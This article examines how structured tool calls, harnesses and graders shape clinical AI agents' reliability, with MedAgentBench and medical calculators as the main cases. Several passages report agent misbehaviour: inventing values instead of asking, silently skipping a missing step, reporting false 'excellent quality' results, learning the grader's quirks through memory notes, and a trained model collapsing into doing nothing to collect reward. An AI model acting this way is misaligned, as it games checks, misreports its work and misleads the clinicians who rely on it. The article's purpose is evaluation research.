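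"Unknown" is a suitable value for a field that records a fact, but not for one that specifies an action, such as which drug a pharmacy should dispense. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts placeholders such as "UNKNOWN" in a tool call as fabrication, just as it does guessed identifiers. Before making a call that writes data, the agent should ask the user for any missing value.

Agents don't reliably ask for missing information. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist without naming the company. The agent picked Apple and added it. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too and left Apple on the list. An agent the researchers had trained for such cases asked for the name first.

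An agent may also ask about a missing value yet say nothing about a missing tool. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B asked how many litres to add when told to fill up a car. When the researchers removed the refuelling tool and the user asked for fuel and an engine start, the model started the engine without mentioning the fuel.

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested this more systematically with a simulated in-car assistant. In 50 tasks, the agent had to resolve an ambiguous request by looking up the answer or asking the driver. GPT-5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 68% of these tasks, but in all three on only 36%. No model reached 50% on the stricter measure, and failures usually came from acting too early.

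In a hospital, an agent may have nobody to ask, for instance when it works through a list of patients overnight. In the phone-call test, Opus gave a useful answer in valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A harness could accept such a refusal instead of an order and pass the reason to a clinician.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

Many engineers suspect that a model reasons worse when it has to answer in JSON. Tam and colleagues reported this effect in 2024, and researchers have since argued about its size and causes.

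*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues against rigid schemas for small models. A model often solves a problem by writing out intermediate steps, and a rigid schema forces those steps into field names, quoted strings and brackets chosen to suit software. A large model can handle the extra work, but for one with fewer than 3 billion weights, the format may make the problem significantly harder.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect on accuracy of requesting a format in the prompt separately from the effect of masking tokens. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic. Among the six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without masking.

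On average, the request did not lower scores for three of the four commercial models. The one severe failure under masking was in mathematics, where GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points when the provider enforced XML, another text format. It gained 2 points when the provider enforced JSON.

In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues go further and conclude that masking itself does no harm. They tested eleven open-weight models on school and competition mathematics and on a puzzle asking for the last letters of several names. When the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, constrained decoding did as well as free decoding or better. The largest and most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that constrained the answer itself and not only its format, such as "exactly four letters".

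Part of the remaining disagreement comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from responses that didn't parse, because they wanted to measure reasoning alone. Nguyen and colleagues counted those responses as wrong, which favours constrained decoding. The second method is fairer for an agent, since a tool call that doesn't parse does nothing.

Both teams agree that reasoning inside the JSON often lowers accuracy. In the letter puzzle, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it put its reasoning in a JSON field, with wide variation between prompts. It averaged 91.6% when it reasoned in prose and a second model call put the answer into JSON. The proof that masking can't hurt treats the reasoning as fixed, so it doesn't apply when the reasoning itself is constrained.

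The practical answer is to let the model think first and constrain only the tool call. Using a second model call to do this nearly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper from Nguyen's group, avoids the second call by switching the grammar on within a single response once the reasoning ends, which added fewer than 15 tokens in the later experiments. The evidence for clinical use is still thin, because Nguyen and colleagues used JSON with one or two fields, whereas a FHIR order has many fields nested in several layers.

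### Rules beyond the schema

A schema that accepts any text as a code will accept an invented one. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) gives an example from a simulated factory. A user asked about faults at the bonding station, and the agent searched for station "BOND-1", but the station's real identifier was S4. The search found nothing, and the agent reported excellent quality at the station, although it had the most faults on the line that week.

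Chethan then compared free-text parameters with parameters restricted to the factory's own identifiers, using the model Qwen3-32B and six simulated sites. The model invented 43% of the identifiers with free text and none with the restriction, which makes invented values impossible.

Those sites had 6 to 14 stations each, but a hospital's catalogue can have tens of thousands of entries, so the harness has to either search the catalogue first and offer the model a short list or check the code afterwards. FHIR's `$validate-code` operation does the second. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* uses it to send combinations of SNOMED CT codes to a terminology server, then turns the server's findings into instructions on how to correct the codes. As in the potassium example, a real code for the wrong drug still passes this check.

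Other rules depend on the situation, such as who may have a drug, after which test, and with whose approval. Developers usually put these rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) instead wrote them as logical statements and had a solver check each call. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true at once.

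A simplified airline rule lets a customer cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The agent proposes to cancel a booking made 30 hours ago. The harness holds the call while a second language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, here the 30 hours since booking. The checker adds the statement that the cancellation is allowed and passes everything to the solver. The statements contradict each other, so the harness blocks the call and shows the agent which ones conflict. The agent may revise its plan up to three times.

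The team tested this on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer service simulation that succeeded τ-bench. The tasks come with 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. The checker reduced the share of invalid writes by an agent running GPT-4.1 from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct writes with the checker, but its overall success rate was slightly higher and it was more consistent over repeated runs.

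The solver's logic is exact, but its facts come from a language model that may misread the conversation. In a hospital, the harness could take many of these facts directly from the record system. The solver also permits a call if any possible value of a missing fact would make the call acceptable. If nobody has recorded whether a patient is pregnant, for example, the solver can permit an order that is acceptable only for patients who are not pregnant, unless the designer has made that fact compulsory.

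Turning the policy into logic was the hardest part. A language model's first attempts didn't run, and after automatic repair they ran but left out many of the rules. A commercial tool from Amazon then produced about 600 lines that covered about 95% of the policy, but it translated permissions without the prohibitions they imply. For example, it allowed cancellations within 24 hours but did not forbid later ones. Winston and colleagues had to find and repair such rules by hand. A hospital would have the same problem with an instruction to replace potassium when the level is below 3.5. A clinician understands that a patient at 4.5 should get none, but the solver will allow the order unless someone adds an explicit rule against it.

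## MedAgentBench: how the interface and the grading changed the scores

The potassium task comes from MedAgentBench, which a team at Stanford released in January 2025. The best model at the time passed 69.67% of the benchmark's tasks, and by 2026 several models passed more than 90%. Part of the rise came from better models, and the rest came from changes in how agents send requests and how software grades them. One model's score can still differ by tens of points between harnesses.

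### The first version

Physicians wrote MedAgentBench's 300 tasks for a simulated record system with 100 patients and about 785,000 entries, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025). The tasks fall into ten types, each a single request repeated for 30 patients. Half only ask for information, such as a patient's age or latest glucose reading. The other half involve adding to the record, such as entering a blood pressure or ordering a test, though often only if the patient meets some condition. Ghafouri found that only three of the 300 tasks require a drug order, so the benchmark barely tests prescribing.

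The agent has nine FHIR functions and at most eight rounds. In each round it must write, as plain text, a GET request with its full web address, a POST request with its payload, or `FINISH` with a list of answers. The harness can't act on text in any other form.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored highest of the twelve models, at 69.67%, followed by GPT-4o at 64.00%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 38.33%, and 54% of its runs ended in an invalid action, often because the model had wrapped its request in the markers that chatbots use to display code. If all those runs failed, Gemini passed about five in six of the others, a higher rate than Claude's overall score. The others may have been easier tasks, but the ranking depended heavily on which models wrote requests in the form the harness expected.

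### Orders that changed no record

When an agent sends a POST request, the harness checks that the payload loads as JSON, then returns a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully" without sending anything to the record system. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) traced this behavior through the benchmark's code in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*. The benchmark's developers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it.

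The grader searches the transcript for POST requests that received the same success message, then compares their payloads with what the task called for. It grades every write from the transcript because no new entry is added to the patient's chart. For 90 of the 150 write tasks, it also consults the live record. It grades the other 60 from the transcript alone.

The first twelve models scored between 0% and 71.33% on these tasks. As Bellibatlu and colleagues note, these scores measure whether a request carried the expected payload, not whether a record changed. This is still worth measuring because a wrong payload would also be wrong on a real server. The harness performs the first of the five checks during the run, and the grader performs parts of the next three afterwards. Neither can perform the fifth, which is to confirm that an order takes effect exactly once.

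The arrangement is harder on agents in one way, because an order with no patient gets the same success message as a correct one, so nothing prompts the agent to fix it. A cautious agent that reads the chart after ordering finds no order and may reasonably send another.

Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a simplification harmless if the interface discloses it, so telling the agent about it would resolve their main complaint. They recommend that the grader check stored data instead of the tool's own report. They sent their findings to the maintainers on 12 September 2026.

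### Typed tools and a memory

In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues rebuilt the agent around GPT-4.1 and ran it on the same 300 tasks. The original agent had to write each web request itself, and it often produced malformed requests or badly encoded parameters. The new agent has typed tools for actions such as searching lab results and creating a drug order. The model fills in the parameters, and the harness builds the request.

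They added two more tools. A calculator evaluates short Python expressions, so the model no longer has to average a list of readings itself. A "finish" tool takes the final answer and enforces the right types, because the grader marks the text `"10"` wrong when the correct answer is the number `10`. They also wrote a new system prompt with instructions to plan before acting and examples of good and bad answers.

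The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, passed 91% of the tasks. That model was newer than any in the first test, and the team also changed the tools, the prompt and the examples, so it's impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the gain. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the agent lacked data that the grader had. To save tokens, the team had capped the agent's searches at 200 entries, while the grader searched up to 5,000.

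Next the team gave the agent a memory. They randomly picked five failed tasks of each type. For each one, a model received the task, the agent's response, the grader's output and the current system prompt, and wrote one to three sentences on how to get the task right. These notes went into the system prompt for every later task. The success rate rose to 98%.

When writing the notes, the model is instructed to think about what "the evaluation function tests", so some notes may have taught the agent about the grader. One task asks for the patient's last HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, and for a new test if the last is more than a year old. It doesn't specify what to do if the patient has never had one. Ordering a test is sensible, and so is doing nothing, since the stated condition isn't met, but the grader requires an order. After a failure, the agent's notes included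 an instruction to return −1 for the missing value and order the test, and the agent then passed every task of this type.

The team tested the memory on tasks it hadn't learned from, but those tasks repeated the same requests for other patients, so a note on how to read a request applied to nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues compare the agent to a new employee who improves through feedback. That comparison would be fair if the feedback came from a clinician who knows what the hospital wants, but it came from the grader. The score of 98% could therefore reflect better clinical judgement, better knowledge of the marking scheme, or both.

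The team also created 300 new tasks. OpenAI's o3 model drafted them from patient records, a physician chose the ten most relevant types, and a team member who had not seen them ran the agent. The agent passed 88.67% of the tasks. In one failure, it was asked to stop drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm. It cancelled one order for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron but missed another because that entry had no code and named the drug only in free text.

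### "Pair this order"

In the potassium task, the agent must order replacement if the level is low, and must also "pair this order" with a blood test at 8 the next morning. If the level is normal, there is no order to pair, so the agent shouldn't book the test. Chen's agent planned to book it "regardless of whether the potassium is low or not".

No schema would catch this error, because the payload for the unwanted test is complete, with the right patient and LOINC code and a valid time. The error is in the decision to send it. Software could catch it with a rule that forbids the morning test when there is no potassium order, but whoever writes that rule must first decide what the request means. Chen and colleagues admit that a person might misread the request too. A doctor who was unsure could ask, but the agent had instructions in its system prompt not to ask clarifying questions.

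An unneeded blood test does little harm. But another passage in the paper describes the agent as ordering potassium itself, regardless of the patient's potassium level, which could be dangerous.

Under a guideline in the system prompt, Z in "if X, then do Y, and also do Z" depends on X unless it is clearly independent. That settles how to read the potassium task, but the agent must still judge what counts as "clearly" independent. For example, a doctor might write, "If her potassium is low, replace it, and also book her usual bloods for tomorrow." An agent that follows the guideline might skip the usual bloods if the patient's potassium is normal.

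The misreading stopped after the team added the HbA1c note, which has nothing to do with potassium. They suggest that the agent had picked up the benchmark's phrasing, but they don't report repeating the runs, so the change could also be due to chance.

### The agent that does nothing

Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (*World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, 2026) wanted to use the benchmark to train a model, and first checked what it rewarded. An agent that called no tools and immediately ended every task with an empty answer passed 41.7% of the version 2 tasks.

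Many tasks require action only if the patient meets some condition, and most of the patients don't. In one of the new task types, the agent should start thyroid treatment or order repeat tests if the patient's results call for it, but only one of the 30 patients needed either.

The paper gives 41.7% as the do-nothing agent's pass rate on all 600 tasks, old and new, but that is inconsistent with its other numbers. The corrected version drops 92 tasks, and the do-nothing agent still passes 45 of the remaining 508. Even if it had passed every dropped task, its total would be 137, or 23% of 600. Based on the counts for each task type, 121 of those 137 would be among the 300 new tasks. That is 40% of the new tasks, so the published figure probably refers to them alone. In that case, Chen's 88.67% on the new tasks is less impressive than it looks, though still good. If Chen's agent passed every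 task that a do-nothing agent would, it passed about 81% of the rest.

Real agents seldom take this shortcut. Ghafouri examined 587 runs that the version 1 grader had accepted and found nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never fetched the lab result needed to justify that decision. The grader does not detect missing look-ups, since it passed all 38 runs from which she had deleted a required lab check, but this did little to inflate the scores of the two models she ran.

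It matters much more in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever earns a reward, and doing nothing was the easiest way to earn one. Mantravadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the uncorrected tasks. Within 200 steps, it failed every task that required action. A hospital that trained an agent this way could end up with one that scores respectably but ignores low potassium.

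For version 3, the team removed surplus no-action cases until they no longer outnumbered the others within any type. The do-nothing agent now passes 8.9%. The team also found several faults in the graders:

- One compared the date of a patient's last scan with the date on the computer's clock, although the records end in the past. By 2025 the right answer had changed for 4 of the 30 patients.
- The heart-rate task asks for averages over 6 and 12 hours. When there were no readings, the grader wanted −1 twice, and it failed agents that gave it once.
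- In orders for potassium and magnesium, the grader wanted the route as plain text, such as "IV". No instruction mentioned this.

The last fault made the grader fail valid orders, because FHIR defines the route as a coded object, and pass orders that a server enforcing the standard should reject. The developers would probably have noticed if the benchmark had sent its writes to a real server.

Mantravadi and colleagues kept the original plain-text harness for their test of existing models on version 3:

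| Model | All 508 tasks | 463 tasks where doing nothing fails | 45 tasks where doing nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.2% | 61.3% | 71.1% |
| Mistral Large | 50.4% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 23.8% | 66.7% |
| Do-nothing agent | 8.9% | 0% | 100% |

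The 463 tasks that the paper labels "action-required" include plain look-ups, such as finding a patient's record number, so the middle column doesn't measure how well a model places orders. The paper nonetheless concludes that most of the models are better at holding back than at acting.

Version 3 probably still has faults. All six models scored 0% on averaging heart rates, even after the team had documented the format, while five of the six scored 100% on averaging glucose readings, which takes the same skill. Without the 30 heart-rate tasks, GPT-5.5 would score about 84%. On the HbA1c task, whose gap the team left unfilled, GPT-5.5 passed 3% and the much older GPT-4o passed 47%, a difference that is hard to explain by clinical ability.

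### One model, several harnesses

Claude's score of 27.6% mostly reflects the format of its responses. According to the paper, the harness rejected 443 of Claude's 554 responses. These counts don't fit the rest of the results, since there were only 508 tasks with one attempt at each. They also leave only 111 accepted responses, fewer than the 140 passes that a score of 27.6% on 508 tasks implies. So the counts can't show what Claude would have scored in a harness that accepted its replies.

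The results by task type are better evidence. Claude passed 97% of the potassium tasks and 97% of the referrals to an orthopaedic surgeon, but 0% of the tasks that ask for a patient's age. Gaps in medical knowledge can't plausibly explain that pattern.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, a paper from a different team, ran version 1 with native tool calls, the structured format that companies train their models to use. The table sets their results beside the plain-text results on version 3's copy of the same tasks:

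| Model | Plain-text requests | Native tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| Claude | 37.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | 93.7% (Opus 4.8) |

Differences between the two Claude models can hardly explain a 56-point gap, even though Opus is the larger. Opus 4.5, an earlier version, scored 92.3% according to R&D World, and Anthropic says it tested that model with native tool use.

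Models using native tool calls still make errors in their writes. *Cura 1T* started from an open model, Kimi-K2.6, which scored 84.7%. That model often chose the right clinical action but left out a required field, used a wrong code or wrote a payload that didn't match the request. One round of training on similar writes for other, invented patients raised the score to 94.3%.

A tool-call format doesn't guarantee a good score either. Mantravadi and colleagues built their own tool-call interface for their training runs, and with it GPT-5.5 produced a passing run on only about 16% of the training tasks. They describe the interface as more demanding, but given the 89.4% in the table, a fault in it seems more likely. When *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration, offered GPT-5.5 the same tools as text commands instead of tool calls, the model's score fell in two kinds of work and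 rose slightly in a third.

Even a harness with good tools can disadvantage some models. *Medmarks* (2026) reran the version 1 questions with version 2's tools, and the open model GLM 4.7 narrowly beat GPT-5.1. But the harness could not pass GPT models' earlier reasoning back to them between tool calls, which may have lowered their scores. In the same test, malformed calls or queries explained only 2.7% of the disagreements between one pair of models and 14.3% between another.

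### Codes the model was never given

An agent may decide correctly that a patient needs magnesium and still fail because it doesn't have the product's code. Mantravadi and colleagues argue that a model can't learn the code by trial and error. In their training setup, a correct order earns at least 1 point and an order with a wrong code loses 0.15, however close the code was, so even a hundred wrong codes give the model no information about the right one. The model can learn a threshold by trial and error, because orders at different potassium levels earn different rewards.

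Their training results fit the argument. Reinforcement learning on the corrected tasks raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.6% to only 18.2%, while training on worked examples, which contain the codes, raised it to 34.1%. The codes explain only part of this difference, because the small model also failed every attempt at many look-ups and so had no successes to learn from on those tasks. A catalogue search in the harness would remove the need to learn codes.

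GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0% on two task types that the paper classes as needing exact codes. Both types concern intravenous magnesium, and one has two tasks while the other has 14. GPT-4o passed three of the 14, so the code can't have been impossible to supply. If Ghafouri is right that only three tasks in version 1 need any drug order, most of the 14 don't need magnesium, and the two models must have failed those for a reason other than the code.

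The paper's text instead lists one magnesium task type and the naloxone task as the two that scored zero, but its table shows GPT-5.5 and Gemini passing 100% of the naloxone tasks. That task is to order naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, for patients who take opioids and don't have any naloxone.

According to the paper, the naloxone order requires the SNOMED code 306181000000106. But version 1 and the paper itself both use that code for a referral to an orthopaedic surgeon, and it can't mean both. Version 2's example of the naloxone task contains no SNOMED code and describes the order only as a 4 mg nasal spray. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have put an orthopaedic code on a nasal spray 20 times out of 20, so the grader behind the table probably didn't check for it.

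The paper describes Qwen3-8B trying to order naloxone with a ServiceRequest, the FHIR resource for tests and referrals, and losing points for choosing the wrong SNOMED code. The paper treats the resource type as correct, although FHIR orders drugs with a MedicationRequest. The grader used in training may have made the same mistake. The paper also reports that training made the model worse at this task, but the fall from 20.8% to 16.7% is a difference of one run out of 24.

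If that grader was checking for the referral code, it penalised every sensible attempt to order naloxone and would have given credit for a referral to an orthopaedic surgeon.

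## Numbers and units: clinical calculators and dose fields

A dose field accepts almost any number, and a model can always produce one, whereas it can't guess a product code. The number may be wrong because the model misread a lab value, recalled an outdated formula or mistook pounds for kilograms. A calculator removes some of these errors. The rest have to be caught by checking the numbers themselves, which hospitals struggled to do long before language models placed orders.

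### What a calculator tool does

Medicine has thousands of formulas that turn a few facts about a patient into a risk score or a dose. A calculator tool implements one of these formulas in code. The model fills in the parameters from the patient's record, and the code does the arithmetic. The calculator in MedAgentBench v2 was simpler because the model had to supply the formula.

The Cockcroft–Gault formula, for instance, estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product. Doctors use it to adjust the doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. For a man, the formula is:

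`(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)`

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, work through the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. His estimated creatinine clearance is 53 × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4), or about 25 mL per minute, and code will calculate this correctly every time.

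But the code multiplies whatever it receives. Suppose the man's chart gives his weight as 106 pounds and the model passes on 106 without converting it to kilograms. The formula now gives 56 mL per minute, which is unremarkable for an old man, so he may get far more of a drug than his kidneys can clear. An error in the creatinine units would be larger but less dangerous, because the result would look wrong. If the laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre, as laboratories in many countries do, and the model passes on 124, the result is 0.3 mL per minute, which is so low that any range check would stop it.

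Agents still give wrong answers much less often when they have calculators. Goodell and colleagues built a set by hand, called OpenMedCalc, for language-model agents. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based ones. Agents also did better with these task-specific calculators than with retrieved text or a general code interpreter.

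*AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to build clinical calculators, because building them by hand is slow. GPT-3.5 screened about 340,000 PubMed articles. GPT-4 then drafted 24,190 calculators from the abstracts and kept the 2,164 that passed its own review. Three annotators examined 100 of these, half of them the most cited and half a random sample of the others, and judged the computing logic correct in 87.6% of cases on average. The calculators also passed 91.6% of 500 unit tests, each of which compared a calculator's output for one set of patient values with an answer worked out separately. They passed 84.0% of 100 harder tests, which included values close to the cutoffs between risk levels, where an error is most likely to change a patient's treatment.

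### Where the remaining errors arise

An agent with a calculator library must choose a calculator, extract the inputs from the record, convert their units and run the code. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong result, and a reader can't tell from the final number which step failed.

Jin and colleagues tested how well AgentMD, running on GPT-4, chooses a calculator, using 350 exam-style questions that describe a patient without naming one. It picked the intended calculator for 82.3% of the questions but answered 87.7% correctly, so on at least 19 questions it reached the right option after picking a different calculator. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can therefore overstate how often an agent picks the intended calculator. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists a stricter test in which GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6% once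 the evaluators marked each step as well as the answer.

Choosing a calculator is probably harder in a hospital, where the agent isn't given an exam-style question. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) has agents query a patient database and decide which calculators apply, and even leading models struggled with both. They also tended not to use tools for arithmetic, so an agent may not call a calculator even when the harness provides one.

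Extraction is now the largest source of error in the best recent system. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write code for the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench, a standard test that pairs patient notes with questions like the kidney example above. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each note and filled in a schema that listed the inputs, their types and their permitted units. The system answered 86.73% of 1,100 questions correctly, compared with 69.46% for Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to answer directly.

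The small model extracted 97.47% of the individual values correctly. The calculators need about six values each, so the 1,100 questions involve roughly 6,600 values, and a 2.5% error rate means more than 160 errors. Of the system's 146 wrong answers, 80 had at least one wrongly extracted value.

In one benchmark case, the model had to calculate the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event in a patient with chest pain. The note mentioned diabetes, hypertension and atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model recorded high cholesterol as false because the note never stated it, and the score came out as 4 instead of 5. A doctor could ask the patient about his cholesterol, but the benchmark treats the drug as proof that it is high. That is debatable, since doctors often prescribe such drugs to middle-aged patients with diabetes, like this 47-year-old, whatever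 their cholesterol.

AgentMD also had trouble with the HEART score. Jin and colleagues ran AgentMD on 698 notes from Yale's emergency department, and physicians reviewed 80 patient-calculator pairs. Where the patient was eligible or partly eligible for the calculator, the physicians judged the calculation fully correct in 52.3% of cases and partly correct in another 28.5%. Results were worst for the HEART score and a rule for neck injuries because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about missing values. The physicians saw only the five patients with the most severe results on each calculator. Errors that inflate a score make a patient more likely to be selected, so accuracy may be lower in this sample than for typical patients.

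When a value was missing, AgentMD was supposed to calculate the best and worst cases and report a range, which was a sensible instruction. For the man on atorvastatin, "4 or 5, depending on his cholesterol" is more useful than either number alone, and the doctor can see what to find out.

Models often make mistakes when they convert units without a tool. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) lists invented conversions among the remaining failures of the models it tested, along with scores that were off by one band. Its notes are in English and follow US conventions, so laboratory values in mmol/L and dates in day/month order would add opportunities for error. A date of 03/04 can mean 4 March or 3 April, which changes a calculated gestational age by more than four weeks.

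The safest approach is for the model to copy the number with its unit and for code to convert it. Zhong and colleagues ask for measured values in this form, and *MeNTi* (2025) lets a calculator call other tools to convert its inputs. The model can still copy the wrong unit, but a person can check a copied unit against the chart, which isn't possible for an unrecorded conversion.

Computation is reliable only if the code is right. Zhong and colleagues compared several ways of writing it:

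| Who wrote the calculators | Crashes | Correct when given the right inputs | Correct when working from the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from memory | 0 | 74.45% | 73.27% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, with look-up and repair | 21 | 84.45% | 76.18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, with look-up and repair | 4 | 89.00% | 82.82% |
| GPT-5.5, with look-up and repair | 0 | 94.91% | 86.73% |

In the first row, every program ran without an error, yet a quarter of the answers were wrong. Looking up the published rules and testing each program on eight examples fixed most of this, but eight random examples can't cover every branch. One program converted doses between steroids by searching the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone where the benchmark has 6.03 mg. A model that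 is bad at arithmetic makes scattered errors, but this program would make the same error for every patient on hydrocortisone, and one repair would fix it for all of them.

Some errors seem to arise when extracted values are passed to the program. Given the right inputs, GPT-5.5's programs failed on 56 questions. In the full run, Zhong and colleagues attribute 66 errors to the programs because every extracted value matched the reference but the answer was still wrong. At least ten of those errors must therefore have involved a value that counted as a match but that the program handled differently from the reference value, perhaps because a date or unit was in another format.

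Calculators written by people also contain errors. Krohn-Grimberghe checked MedCalc-Bench's own code against the published formulas and found more than 20 errors. One program looked for a misspelled field, `liver_diease`, that no patient had, so it gave every patient with liver disease zero points for the condition and reported no error. Another program, which adds up a patient's opioid dose, gave patches of the strong opioid fentanyl about an eighteenth of their proper weight. Faulty code also produced some of the benchmark's reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found that at least 27.3% of the original test answers were outside the permitted tolerance or impossible to compute. Scores from before the corrected version are therefore hard to interpret.

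Current models do well on this test if they don't have to remember the formulas. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to the prompt, GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, improved from 51.9% to 81.5%. He then gave the 198 cases it still got wrong to GPT-5.2, which solved 140 of them with search and tools. Assuming GPT-5.2 would also solve every case GLM-4.6V got right, it would score about 95% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing new Python for each case, scored 86.24%, about the same as Zhong's system. The reason to use a fixed library is therefore more that it is easier to inspect than that it is more accurate, because a pharmacist can review 55 programs once instead of a new one for every patient.

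### Long tables and long task lists

In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, gave nine models tables of real emergency visits, with 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns, and asked how many visits met certain conditions. On questions that combined several conditions, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time when it replied at once and 77.4% when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest. Adding rows reduced accuracy much more than adding columns did.

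GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it wrote Python code and the researchers ran it. A program can count 25 rows as easily as 5. However, the code test used only 50 tables per model, and not every model benefited from it. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at reasoning through these questions, at 85.8%, but 98% of its replies in the code test weren't valid JSON. The researchers had also excluded visits with missing data, so no program had to handle a blank field.

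The models in this study are old, and newer ones would probably do better on 25 rows. But a patient's chart can have thousands of rows, so an agent that needs the latest potassium value or the average of a week's readings should use code to sort and average them.

Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, varied the number of tasks instead. Each batch mixed three kinds of work: finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and all the tools. In the other, a controller gave each task to a separate agent with one tool, then collected the answers. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference:

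| Models | Arrangement | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models pooled | One agent for the batch | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Four models pooled | One agent per task | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | One agent for the batch | 96% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | One agent per task | 96% | 91.4% |

The pooled figures exaggerate the effect. One of the four models was Llama 2, a 2023 model that can take in only about 4,000 tokens. Many of the large single-agent batches for Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B failed early and returned no JSON. GPT-4.1 mini is the better test, and its accuracy still fell by 62 points. The single agent's input grew with every task and tool result, so a batch of 80 used 3.9 million tokens, compared with 60,000 for the separate agents. The separate agents also had an easier task because the controller had already chosen the tool, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of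 the long input.

A harness that checks doses for 80 patients should start a fresh run for each patient. This takes almost no work to implement, and the evidence that it helps is strong, even if the explanation is incomplete.

The same paper appears to contain a unit error. It reports that GPT-4.1 mini, with separate agents, took 9,728 seconds over five tasks, which is nearly three hours for 3,700 tokens. If the unit were milliseconds, the time would be about ten seconds, which is far more plausible.

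### The 160 mg order

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was admitted to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, containing 160 mg of trimethoprim, but he took 38½ tablets. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, later investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

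A doctor first ordered a drug for a boy by weight, in milligrams per kilogram. A pharmacist then asked her to change the dose to 160 mg. Salber (2015) explains in a book review, *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, that the ordering screen kept the unit from the previous entry. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the system recorded 160 mg per kilogram. Each tablet contained 160 mg, so this came to one tablet per kilogram of body weight, and the boy evidently weighed about 38½ kg.

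The doctor typed the correct number, but the field was set to the wrong unit, so she could look at what she had typed and see no mistake. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* incorrectly describes the cause as a wrong number in a single field.

The system flagged the dose, but it produced so many alerts, often about trivial matters, that clinicians routinely dismissed them. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports from a talk by Wachter that the system didn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones. The doctor and the pharmacist both let the order through, and a pharmacy robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the dose was large and considered asking a colleague, who was busy. Instead, according to GBH's *when technology and patient care collide* (2016), she scanned the barcode, which confirmed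 that the order was for that many tablets. The boy had a seizure but recovered.

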